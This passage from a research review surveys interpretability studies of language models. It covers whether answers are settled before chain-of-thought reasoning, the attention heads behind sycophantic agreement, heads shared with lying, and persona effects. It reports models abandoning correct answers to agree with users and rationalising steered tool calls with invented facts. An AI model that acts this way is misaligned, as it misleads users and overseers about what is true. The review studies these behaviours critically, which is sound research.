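In one case, the user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Such rationalising was common. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the written reasoning in When2Call cases where it made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on a category for 58 cases, and in 53 of these they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions.

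The steering doesn't quite show that the state at the end of the prompt determined the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from that position, but they applied it to the whole prompt and to everything the model then wrote, including the start of the tool call. A sharper test would patch only the last prompt token. The probes' high scores may also reflect prompts that list no tools, where a probe could do well just by detecting that the list is empty.

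### Yes or no before "step by step"

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are not reasoning models, but they will reason in writing if asked. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion fits the given facts.

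Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream x at the final colon. Their difference-of-means probe requires only two averages:

w = (mean of x when the model went on to answer yes) − (mean of x when it went on to answer no)

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between its activation x and the direction w, so a higher score means that x points more toward "yes".

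The models answered with a letter, A or B. Cox and colleagues randomised which letter stood for which answer and sorted the activations by the answer's meaning, so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting a bias toward one letter. Wong and colleagues had shuffled the letters for the same reason.

For 50 correctly answered questions per model and task, the researchers also replaced the written reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the ranges across the five models.

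| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe generally worked worst on tasks where reasoning helped most. On logical deduction, for example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, and the answer was hard to predict in advance.

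A model that can answer when an ellipsis replaces its reasoning has not necessarily settled on the answer beforehand. On logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers, even in models where the probe scored only about 0.7. These models may have worked out the answer after the ellipsis, when they had to give one. Early answers are also easy to overturn with misleading reasoning, which changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms even though the probe was almost perfect on that task.

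Steering along w changed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same length, especially in the larger models. Some steered replies contained invented premises, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. The steering again covered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so Cox and colleagues don't claim to have edited a commitment the model made before reasoning.

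They also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that in reasoning models the answer depends more on what the model writes. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering tests because its architecture requires a different technique, so the steering method may have failed on this model.

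### Predicting the answer or the next word

A probe placed inside the chain of thought may also detect the final answer because the model is about to write it, even if the model has not yet chosen it. Models often name several candidates in their reasoning before choosing one, and just before each name appears, the residual stream must contain the information that produces it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B write out its working on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations. The probe's accuracy was 0.182, about the same as guessing, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before.

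They then looked at the token just before the working first mentioned a wrong candidate, using only cases in which it had not yet named the right one. At that position they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer. Accuracy was 0.966 for the next candidate (chance was 0.234) and 0.221 for the final answer (chance was 0.186). Han and colleagues call the difference, after subtracting chance from each, the emission gap:

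(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.575. To check the final-answer probe's sensitivity, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen's activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 0.317. The probe would probably have detected a natural signal of that kind and strength, but it could have missed an answer in another format.

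A patching experiment replaced the layer-20 activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model wrote the other name next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. This fits the view that the activation mostly concerned the next word, although the experiment was exploratory and had no preset threshold for how small an effect would count as none.

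Their follow-up gave the opposite result. It used Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on exam questions with lettered options, and a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far. They tested the probe at every position where the next letter mentioned differed from the final answer. Its accuracy was 0.628 above the baseline for the final answer but only 0.230 above it for the next letter. The probe could predict the final answer even before any option appeared in the reasoning. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was not simply detecting the correct answer.

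The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes failed to train, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

The emission problem probably doesn't affect probes at the end of the prompt, because the model is about to start reasoning there rather than name an answer. But those probes may still detect a fact about the question that usually leads to the answer, rather than a decision. Cox and colleagues suggest something similar, that the direction they found represents a general concept such as implausibility, which is enough to determine the answer in context. Testing the probe on questions that the model gets wrong would help here too, because the model's choice then differs from the correct answer.

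### Stopping the reasoning early

Early-stopping tests can track a model's answer without a probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes one called forced answering, in which researchers cut off the reasoning at some point, prompt the same model for its final choice, and apply softmax to the logits of the option letters. Repeating this at many points shows how the answer develops.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the first position at which the model favours its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and after which its favoured answer does not change. This is a better measure than the first correct reply, because the model may still change its answer after that reply. The lead is the number of tokens between the point of commitment and the point where the text reveals the answer.

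In arithmetic, a model stopped early in its reasoning rarely gives the right answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 grade-school word problems and asked for the answer after each step of its reasoning. Accuracy was 1.5% with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full chain. After the first step, the model could answer fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually got right. The 7-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

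*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also found that models doing arithmetic settled on a stable answer near the end of the chain of reasoning. The models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt but did worse when stopped partway through the reasoning, so an answer can evidently be available before a model commits to it.

Models can also commit to an answer much earlier. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested three model families on four reasoning benchmarks and often found a single step after which the probability of the final answer hardly changed. In some configurations, up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. The steps before it did affect the answer. The position of the commitment step depended more on the model family than on task difficulty. The early choice can also be wrong. *The Image Still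 Has a Say* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning.

Cutting off or editing a chain of thought changes the text the model reads, which can affect the answer in unintended ways. When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-7B correct working that ended with a wrong answer, it repeated the wrong answer every time. The 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1% of the time. So, at least in smaller models, corrupting the last step may change the answer mainly because the answer is written there.

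In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) added a control for the change in format. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones, so the content had a modest influence.

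### One model, with and without reasoning

The decision to speak or stay silent is also an exception to the early decisions about tools. Before the reasoning, Mendi and Bent's probe predicted it with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, though it may have been picking up a decision the model had already written down. A text-only classifier would also show how much of the tool-call result comes from easy cues such as an empty list.

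They also fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately. In this version, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for predictions from the text alone. So whether a choice is present at the end of the prompt depends on the question and on how the model was trained and used.

### Sentences that commit a model to agreeing

A single sentence in the chain of thought can also change which answer the reasoning is moving toward. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for such sentences in cases of sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer to agree with a user. In each conversation, the user expressed uncertainty or a personal stake in a topic, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko tested four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, only on questions they usually answered correctly without this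 pressure.

For each sentence, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the share of correct answers without it minus the share with it. A sycophantic anchor is a sentence whose importance is at least 0.5, such as one that lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%.

In one example, a user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that "tidal waves and sedimentation" are typical of the edges of tectonic plates. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and shifted toward the user's suggestion. The log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

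In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Duszenko examined most closely, anchors were most common 5 to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Across the four models, probes for sycophancy had a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68% at the last token of the prompt and 73 to 78% at the anchor. Guessing would give 50%. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. This seems right for the Llama model, which started at 55%. But in the smallest model, about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was already present at the end of the prompt.

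The probes did not always do better than a classifier that used only the words. With a lower threshold for anchors, the Llama probe scored 92% and the classifier 77%, but in Falcon-H1R-7B the probe scored 67% and the classifier 76%.

The word "commits" also slightly overstates what an anchor does. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors in 509 responses, nearly three per response, and each lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points in total unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have turned back toward the right answer after an anchor.

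### What the prompt can settle

The choices that probes detect before the reasoning are mostly ones a model could plausibly make without writing anything down, such as whether a tool fits a request or whether an iPhone could have been at the Battle of Iwo Jima. Even these choices are often provisional. When an answer depends on several intermediate results, as in arithmetic and logical deduction, the model mostly works it out while writing the reasoning. Agreement with a user seems to start as a slight leaning at the end of the prompt, and the reasoning then strengthens or reverses it. This division is rough because when a model commits to an answer also depends on its family and training.

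None of these experiments varied the persona. Mendi and Bent gave the model one fixed role, as a discussion facilitator, and the pressure in Duszenko's conversations came from the user's character rather than the model's. To learn whether an early decision not to call a tool reflects the Assistant's caution, researchers could give the same requests to a cautious character and a reckless one, and check whether the probe's predictions differ before the reasoning begins.

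## Changing the answer to agree with a user

In Duszenko's experiments, sycophantic anchors moved a model toward a user's wrong answer over several sentences of reasoning. A model that has to answer immediately can also adopt the user's wrong answer. The whole change then happens before the model writes its first token, and researchers can look for the layers and attention heads responsible.

### Three versions of a question

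Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exam questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering, each in three versions. The plain version has only the question and four options. In their example, the model correctly answers (D), helium. The opinion version adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches to (B). The label-swapped version contains no opinion, but swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen while leaving their texts in place. Helium is now (B), so the model again answers (B), this time correctly.

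Patching between only the plain and opinion versions would find every component that helps change the letter from D to B. These include heads that bring the user's opinion to the last token and heads that would find the letter for any question. The label swap makes the same letter change without an opinion in the prompt, so it reveals only the heads that retrieve an answer. A head that matters in the opinion version but not in the label-swapped one probably carries the opinion.

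Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model still answered correctly after they swapped letters or texts. At least one wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of these, and the patching experiments used only those questions. The results therefore describe what happens when Llama agrees with a wrong opinion, but don't explain how it keeps its correct answer on the other questions.

The researchers copied the last token's activation from the plain version into each of the other versions, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped version, this had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. Likewise, the logit lens put all four letters near 25% until layer 16. In the opinion version, copying the activation began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. So something that later causes the wrong answer reaches the last token about five layers before any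 answer is visible there. Chen and colleagues call its arrival "opinion registration" and the step that starts at layer 17 "answer retrieval".

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 on, the heads' effects in the opinion version and the label-swapped version had a correlation of 0.85. Below layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, because some early heads had a strong effect in the opinion version and hardly any in the label-swapped version. They call the ten strongest early heads "opinion heads" and the ten strongest late ones "answer retrieval heads".

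Probes on what each head wrote to the last token supported the division between opinion heads and retrieval heads. When the prompt included the user's opinion, probes on the opinion heads predicted the user's wrong answer well and the correct answer poorly. Probes on the retrieval heads predicted whichever answer the model was about to give.

In Llama, a few opinion heads cause most of the agreement with the user. Patching four of them with activations from the plain version reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating a single head, by setting its output to zero, raised accuracy in the opinion version by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy in the plain version by at most 6. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the agreement.

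Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B have the same two stages, with retrieval starting at layers 18 and 28 respectively, but more heads carry the user's opinion. Patching the top ten heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and ablating any single head raised accuracy by less than 18 points. Having only a handful of heads to switch off may therefore be specific to Llama.

### What the opinion heads carry

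An opinion head might write the user's answer itself or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user named". Chen and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copying a head's output from one question into the other. A copied answer should still have its effect there, but a reference should lose most of its meaning because the new prompt lacks the option it refers to. Copying the output of retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second. Opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, so they probably carry mostly a reference, which the retrieval heads then turn into an answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar order in Olmo, where the position of the chosen option reached the last token before its symbol did.

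The opinion heads also work outside multiple-choice questions. On trivia questions with free-form answers, 8 of the 10 strongest early heads were the same, and the effects of all early heads correlated with the original ones at 0.85. The overlap was also eight of ten when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer, and when the user described the answer without naming it, calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The last result makes simple copying an unlikely explanation. Also, none of the ten heads qualified as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it.

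### "Are you sure?"

A user can also object without proposing another answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In this case, only 4 of the top 10 early heads were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some of the new heads promoted a change of answer here, though they had worked slightly against agreement when the user named an answer.

The user offers no answer here, so these heads must do something other than carry the user's answer. Probing showed that several of them strongly encode the model's original, correct answer in the second turn. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress this answer, leaving another option with the highest logit. The inference is reasonable, because replacing the heads' output with their output from before the objection restored the correct answer. It would be firmer if a direct measurement showed that the heads lower the correct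 letter's logit.

The evidence covers only two models, Llama and Mistral. When a user merely expressed doubt, Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew and Mistral on 10.7%. Gemma did so on only 0.8%, which left 12 examples, too few to study.

### Do late layers override the truth?

In an earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues added a statement to exam questions saying that the user believed a randomly chosen wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed the user's answer scoring increasingly higher than the correct one between layers 16 and 19. They concluded that a user's opinion overrides learned knowledge in the late layers.

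Wang and colleagues point out that, in their curves, the correct answer never built up a strong lead at any layer when the prompt included an opinion. "Override" suggests something different, that the model first favours the right answer and then loses it.

The patching experiment doesn't show where the change starts. It covered only one layer in each model, the one where the output distributions differed most. In Llama this was layer 32, the last. Patching there could increase or decrease sycophancy, but this would happen wherever the change started, because the model's answer is computed directly from the last layer's output.

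Chen and colleagues reproduced the late separation in the logit lens. Their sweep also located a cause of the wrong answer at the last token by about layer 12, where the logit lens detects nothing. The label swap showed that the heads at layer 17 and above are the ones that retrieve answers when nobody has expressed an opinion. The late layers seem to retrieve answers as usual but from a misleading reference, so no special override is needed to explain the wrong answer.

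### Pressure from other models

Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this explanation with pressure from other AI models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions with replies from three models, all supporting the same wrong answer. They counted Llama as giving in if its activation at layer 25 was closer to the typical activation for the wrong answer than for the right one. By this measure, it gave in on 75.75% of questions, compared with 44% when one user aggressively insisted on the wrong answer.

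The pressure lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.764. Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the activation from an unpressured run into the pressured one. This recovered nothing at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14, 0.668 at layer 16, and 96.8% of the gap from layer 18 on. As in other sweeps at the last token, the rise is the informative part, and here it occurs between layers 14 and 18. Within those layers, patching the attention outputs restored much of the right answer's probability, while patching the MLPs had no detectable effect. Mistral showed the same pattern.

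These layers include some where Chen and colleagues found the opinion arriving and some where retrieval begins. The experiment had no label-swapped version, so it can't separate the two. The window does not depend on having several models in the prompt, since most of the recovery occurred in the same layers in a smaller test with 50 calculation questions and a single insistent user.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

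A model that agrees with a user's false belief may have missed the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between users who stated a wrong belief and users who stated a correct one. Pandey also ranked them by how much their output differed between false and true statements with no user involved, a setting the paper calls factual lying. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. There was also some overlap, usually smaller, with the heads that respond to an instruction to lie.

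In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the 13 shared heads raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%. Chen and colleagues' ablation lowered agreement, but the two studies select different heads. The 13 shared heads come from comparing wrong opinions with correct ones, which finds heads that respond to falsehood. Silencing them should remove a signal that the user is wrong and so increase agreement. Chen and colleagues compared an opinion with no opinion, which finds heads that carry whatever the user said, so silencing those should reduce agreement.

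Pandey's title overstates the evidence. Gemma's accuracy at judging statements barely changed when the shared heads were silenced, from 69% to 70%, so other components must be enough to tell true statements from false ones. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. Its accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing on a true-or-false task, so it could not have shown any damage. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' output with its average made no clear difference, although removing a direction for sycophancy from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 and 27 points. A more cautious reading is that many of the same heads respond to a user's error and to false statements generally, but their effect on agreement varies between models.

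### The same heads before assistant training

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base model Llama-3.1-8B to see whether post-training creates the opinion heads. A base model has no fixed convention that "I" means the user, so they replaced the opinion with a bare assertion, "The answer is (B)", and used the same wording for the instruction-tuned model. Seven of the top ten opinion heads and nine of the top ten retrieval heads were the same in both models.

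Post-training barely changed the average effect of the retrieval heads, which was 0.117 in one model and 0.118 in the other. The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the ten by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates this difference somewhat. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger after tuning.

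The two other studies give weaker evidence about base models. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned models from four families on the same questions under three kinds of pressure, and the base models gave in at least as often as the tuned ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. According to the logit lens, the wrong answer took the lead at nearly the same layers in both kinds of model. But the patching results come only from instruction-tuned models, so we can only infer that the base models use the same mechanism. Pandey found that 7 of the top 15 heads coincided in the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, about ten times as many as expected by chance, but this overlap doesn't show that the heads affect whether the base model agrees.

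Three of the seven models Wang and colleagues tested (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) had no assistant training either, and they agreed with a self-described beginner 51 to 91% of the time. These models had little knowledge of the answers for the user's opinion to override. When they didn't follow the user, they chose the correct option 30 to 33% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining options.

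### How firmly a model holds its answer

A base model may also give in more often simply because it was less sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the influence of a suggestion from the firmness of the answer. The lead is the logit difference between the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push is the amount of lead that a suggestion takes away:

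push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose "I think the answer is B" has a push of 2. A model whose original answer leads B by 1 will switch to B, while a model whose answer leads by 6 will keep it with a lead of 4. If we count only changed answers, the second model looks more independent, although the suggestion moved both by the same amount.

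Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, which could explain much of why the tuned models seemed resistant in Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison. Every base model already moved toward a suggested answer, and generally moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the base and released models agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the movement is not deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, moved the models at least half as far as the professor's statement did.

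The result was different when the user only expressed doubt, replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers at nearly every level of firmness, while the released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and 6 to 52% of their firmest ones.

This fits well with the separate heads that Chen and colleagues found. A claim in the prompt acts through heads that the base model already has, while "Are you sure?" engages largely different heads and produces a behaviour mostly absent before post-training. But Chen and colleagues did not test bare doubt, such as "Are you sure?", on the base model. Post-training may have created the suppressing heads or repurposed existing ones.

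### Which stage of training adds agreement

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies. Next comes preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table gives the range across the three models.

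| Kind of sycophancy | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer after a rebuttal | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Sharing the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise in the last two rows. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The first row doesn't necessarily conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models kept their answers in conversation. The rebuttals here escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, so they gave the base models claims to follow as well as expressing doubt.

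Preference training can pass sycophancy on to a model even when the replies it trains on look neutral. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) audited the preference data for OLMo-3-7B and found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement. In each pair of replies, one model had written the preferred reply and another the rejected one. The more sycophantic the preferred reply's model was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

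The distinction between base model and assistant is also less sharp than these comparisons assume. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's first answer, then had the user disagree with it. In most lineages, the models already yielded to the user before post-training. In OLMo-3-7B, a user's disagreement at first raised the chance of a reversed verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. This difference rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers had added instruction data to a late phase of pre-training. In Apertus 8B, however, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

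Base models also changed their answers after bare challenges more often in Huang and Cai's study than in Yao and colleagues' study. This may be partly because Huang and Cai wrote the verdicts that were challenged, and a base model is less likely to keep a verdict written for it than an answer it already favoured.

### A trait of the Assistant or a response to context

Agreement with a user appears to be both, at different steps. The base version of Llama changed its answer after an unsupported assertion in a text without a user or an assistant. A text that has just stated "The answer is (B)" will probably continue in the same way, and a model can predict this without simulating a character who wants to please anyone. The attention heads that carry such a claim and those that retrieve an answer are largely inherited from the base model.

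Post-training strengthened the opinion heads in Llama. In most of the model lineages that Yao and colleagues tested, it also added a tendency to give way when a user expresses doubt without giving a reason. Both changes would suit a polite, accommodating Assistant, but they could also be shared by every character the post-trained model plays. None of these studies changed the character answering the question, so they don't rule this out. Researchers can steer sycophancy as a character trait with a persona vector, but they haven't tested whether that vector is linked to the opinion heads. The model might register the user's opinion as strongly when playing a stubborn character as when playing the Assistant, and differ only in how its retrieval heads respond.

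What post-training adds varies from one chat model to another. Huang and Cai tried to predict which moral cases a released model would yield on, starting from its answers without pressure. For stated opinions, adding data from the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 to 98% of the remaining prediction error. Data from the base model removed at most 15%, and data from the best model with different post-training on the same base removed at most 44%. In one case, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes-3, a chat model built on a Llama base, would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. Another assistant from the same base may well hold firm on that case and give way on a different one.

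## Answering test questions in an assigned character

The simplest way to change which character answers a question is to change one word in the system prompt, the instruction that comes before the user's first message. If "You are a good student" becomes "You are a bad student" and the exam question stays the same, any difference in the answer comes from that word.

### One word in the system prompt

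In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answer about 14,000 MMLU questions in assigned characters. They repeated part of the study with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They used 16 student identities in four groups of four: racial or national words such as "Asian" and "British", colour words such as "White" and "Yellow", praise such as "good" and "sharp", and insults such as "bad" and "dumb". Each word is a single token. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The model had to answer immediately with a letter.

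The average effects were tiny. The probability of the correct letter was about a quarter of a percentage point (0.0027) lower with insults than with words of praise. This difference was statistically clear, but the racial and colour words showed no consistent pattern. The counts for the 1B model show that individual answers changed more often than these averages suggest.

| First identity | Second identity | Right only as the first | Right only as the second |
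|---|---|---|---|
| good student | bad student | 272 | 245 |
| dumb student | bad student | 237 | 255 |
| good student | sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| helpful assistant | Asian student | 262 | 227 |
| helpful assistant | White student | 300 | 246 |

The "good student" got 50.6% of the questions right and the "bad student" 50.4%. On 517 questions, one was right and the other wrong, but the "dumb" and "bad" students, both poor students, also differed in this way on 492 questions. So most of these differences probably don't come from the model pretending to be less able. A small model that gets half the questions wrong must often score the top answer letters almost equally, so a slight disturbance can change which one it picks.

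This fits the conclusion of *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) that personas in system prompts do not improve performance on objective questions. Personas matter more when the role helps define the task. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared real role-play requests with and without the persona. It found that the persona improved the parts of the work that depended on the role, but increased the risk that the model would make factual errors or ignore constraints.

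A persona can also change much of a model's internal activity without changing its test score. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared activations with and without a system prompt in 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Persona prompts noticeably altered about half of the layers on average, more than any other type of prompt tested. The Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61% of layers and the kindergarten teacher prompt altered 36%. Much of this change presumably concerns how the character talks, which has little bearing on which multiple-choice answer the model picks.

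### From the identity word to the letter

To trace how the word affects the answer, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of identities. For each pair, they kept only the questions the model got right under the first identity and wrong under the second. They then copied the output of one MLP or attention layer from the first run into the second, and measured how much the correct letter's logit rose relative to the average logit of the four letters.

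In the 1B model, which has 16 layers, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had consistently larger effects than other layers. Patching the first MLP at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the letters' logits, so they must influence the answer through later components. Poonia and Jain propose that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers uses to shape the answer.

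Poonia and Jain replaced only what the first MLP added to the identity word's vector, leaving the old word's own vector in the residual stream. Replacing the whole vector at the start would have worked trivially, as it did with Pola and Balasubramanian's keywords. Later layers evidently get most of their information about the persona from the MLP's addition. It is less certain that this addition represents anything as rich as a persona, since the patch shows only that it distinguishes one word from another.

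Poonia and Jain also patched single attention heads in the 1B model. Eight heads clearly helped the model choose the correct letter, and four worked against it. Heads 9.25 (layer 9, head 25), 10.25, 11.26, 13.3 and 13.14 attended more to racial identity words than to other identity words. The last three often attended more to colour words too, while 13.16 did so only for colour words. Head 15.25 attended more to praise and insults. The best evidence that the two stages are connected is that when they copied early MLP outputs from a "good student" run into an "Asian student" run, the heads that favoured racial words attended much less to the identity word.

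The proposed path is plausible, but the evidence for particular heads is limited. It comes from one small model, and the attention patterns were identified by manually inspecting five questions per subject. In Qwen, MLP layer 18 and attention layer 1 also had large effects that the proposal doesn't explain. All three models had assistant training, so we don't know whether their base models handle identity words the same way.

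Copying activations from the "helpful assistant" into the "Asian student" improved the answers, and Poonia and Jain infer that the patched components had introduced a bias that hampers reasoning. This conclusion goes too far, because they had selected the 262 questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, where any successful transfer would be an improvement. On the 227 questions with the opposite result, the same transfer would presumably have made the answers worse.

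### Adding a persona to a task

A persona can influence more in a long reply than in a one-letter answer. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts such as "As Karl Marx, comment on whether universal basic income is a good policy" in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and two small Qwen 2.5 models. Xu wanted to know whether the effects of the persona and the task on the residual stream add together.

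This takes four prompts: one with a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person") and a neutral task (giving advice on a difficult decision), one that changes only the persona, one that changes only the task, and one that changes both. Suppose the vector at the last prompt token had only two numbers, as follows:

- neutral persona, neutral task: (1, 1)
- Marx, neutral task: (3, 1)
- neutral persona, basic income: (1, 4)

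Assigning the character of Marx changes the neutral vector, (1, 1), by (2, 0), and asking about basic income changes it by (0, 3). If the effects add, the prompt with both should give (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (3, 4). Suppose it actually gives (3, 5). The remaining (0, 1) is an interaction, an effect that occurs only when Marx discusses basic income. Even so, the actual change of (2, 4) points in almost the same direction as the predicted change of (2, 3), with a cosine of 0.99.

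At layer 14 of Gemma, the median cosine between the predicted and actual changes was 0.87 at the last prompt token and 0.94 at the first token of the reply. Xu then replaced the real vector at the last prompt token with the predicted one and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities over the next ten tokens. The measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The median divergence was 0.0004 for a replacement at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. So adding the two effects gives a good substitute for the real vector in the early and middle layers but a poor one later. The pattern was similar with longer personas and more tasks.

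The very low values at early layers are weaker evidence than they seem. Little information about the persona may have reached the last token by layer 6, and later layers can still get it from the prompt, so even a crude substitute might do no harm. Another of Xu's tests strengthens this concern. Xu searched 80-token replies for words typical of each persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer.

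| Change to Gemma's input or activations | Replies with at least one typical word |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 24 |
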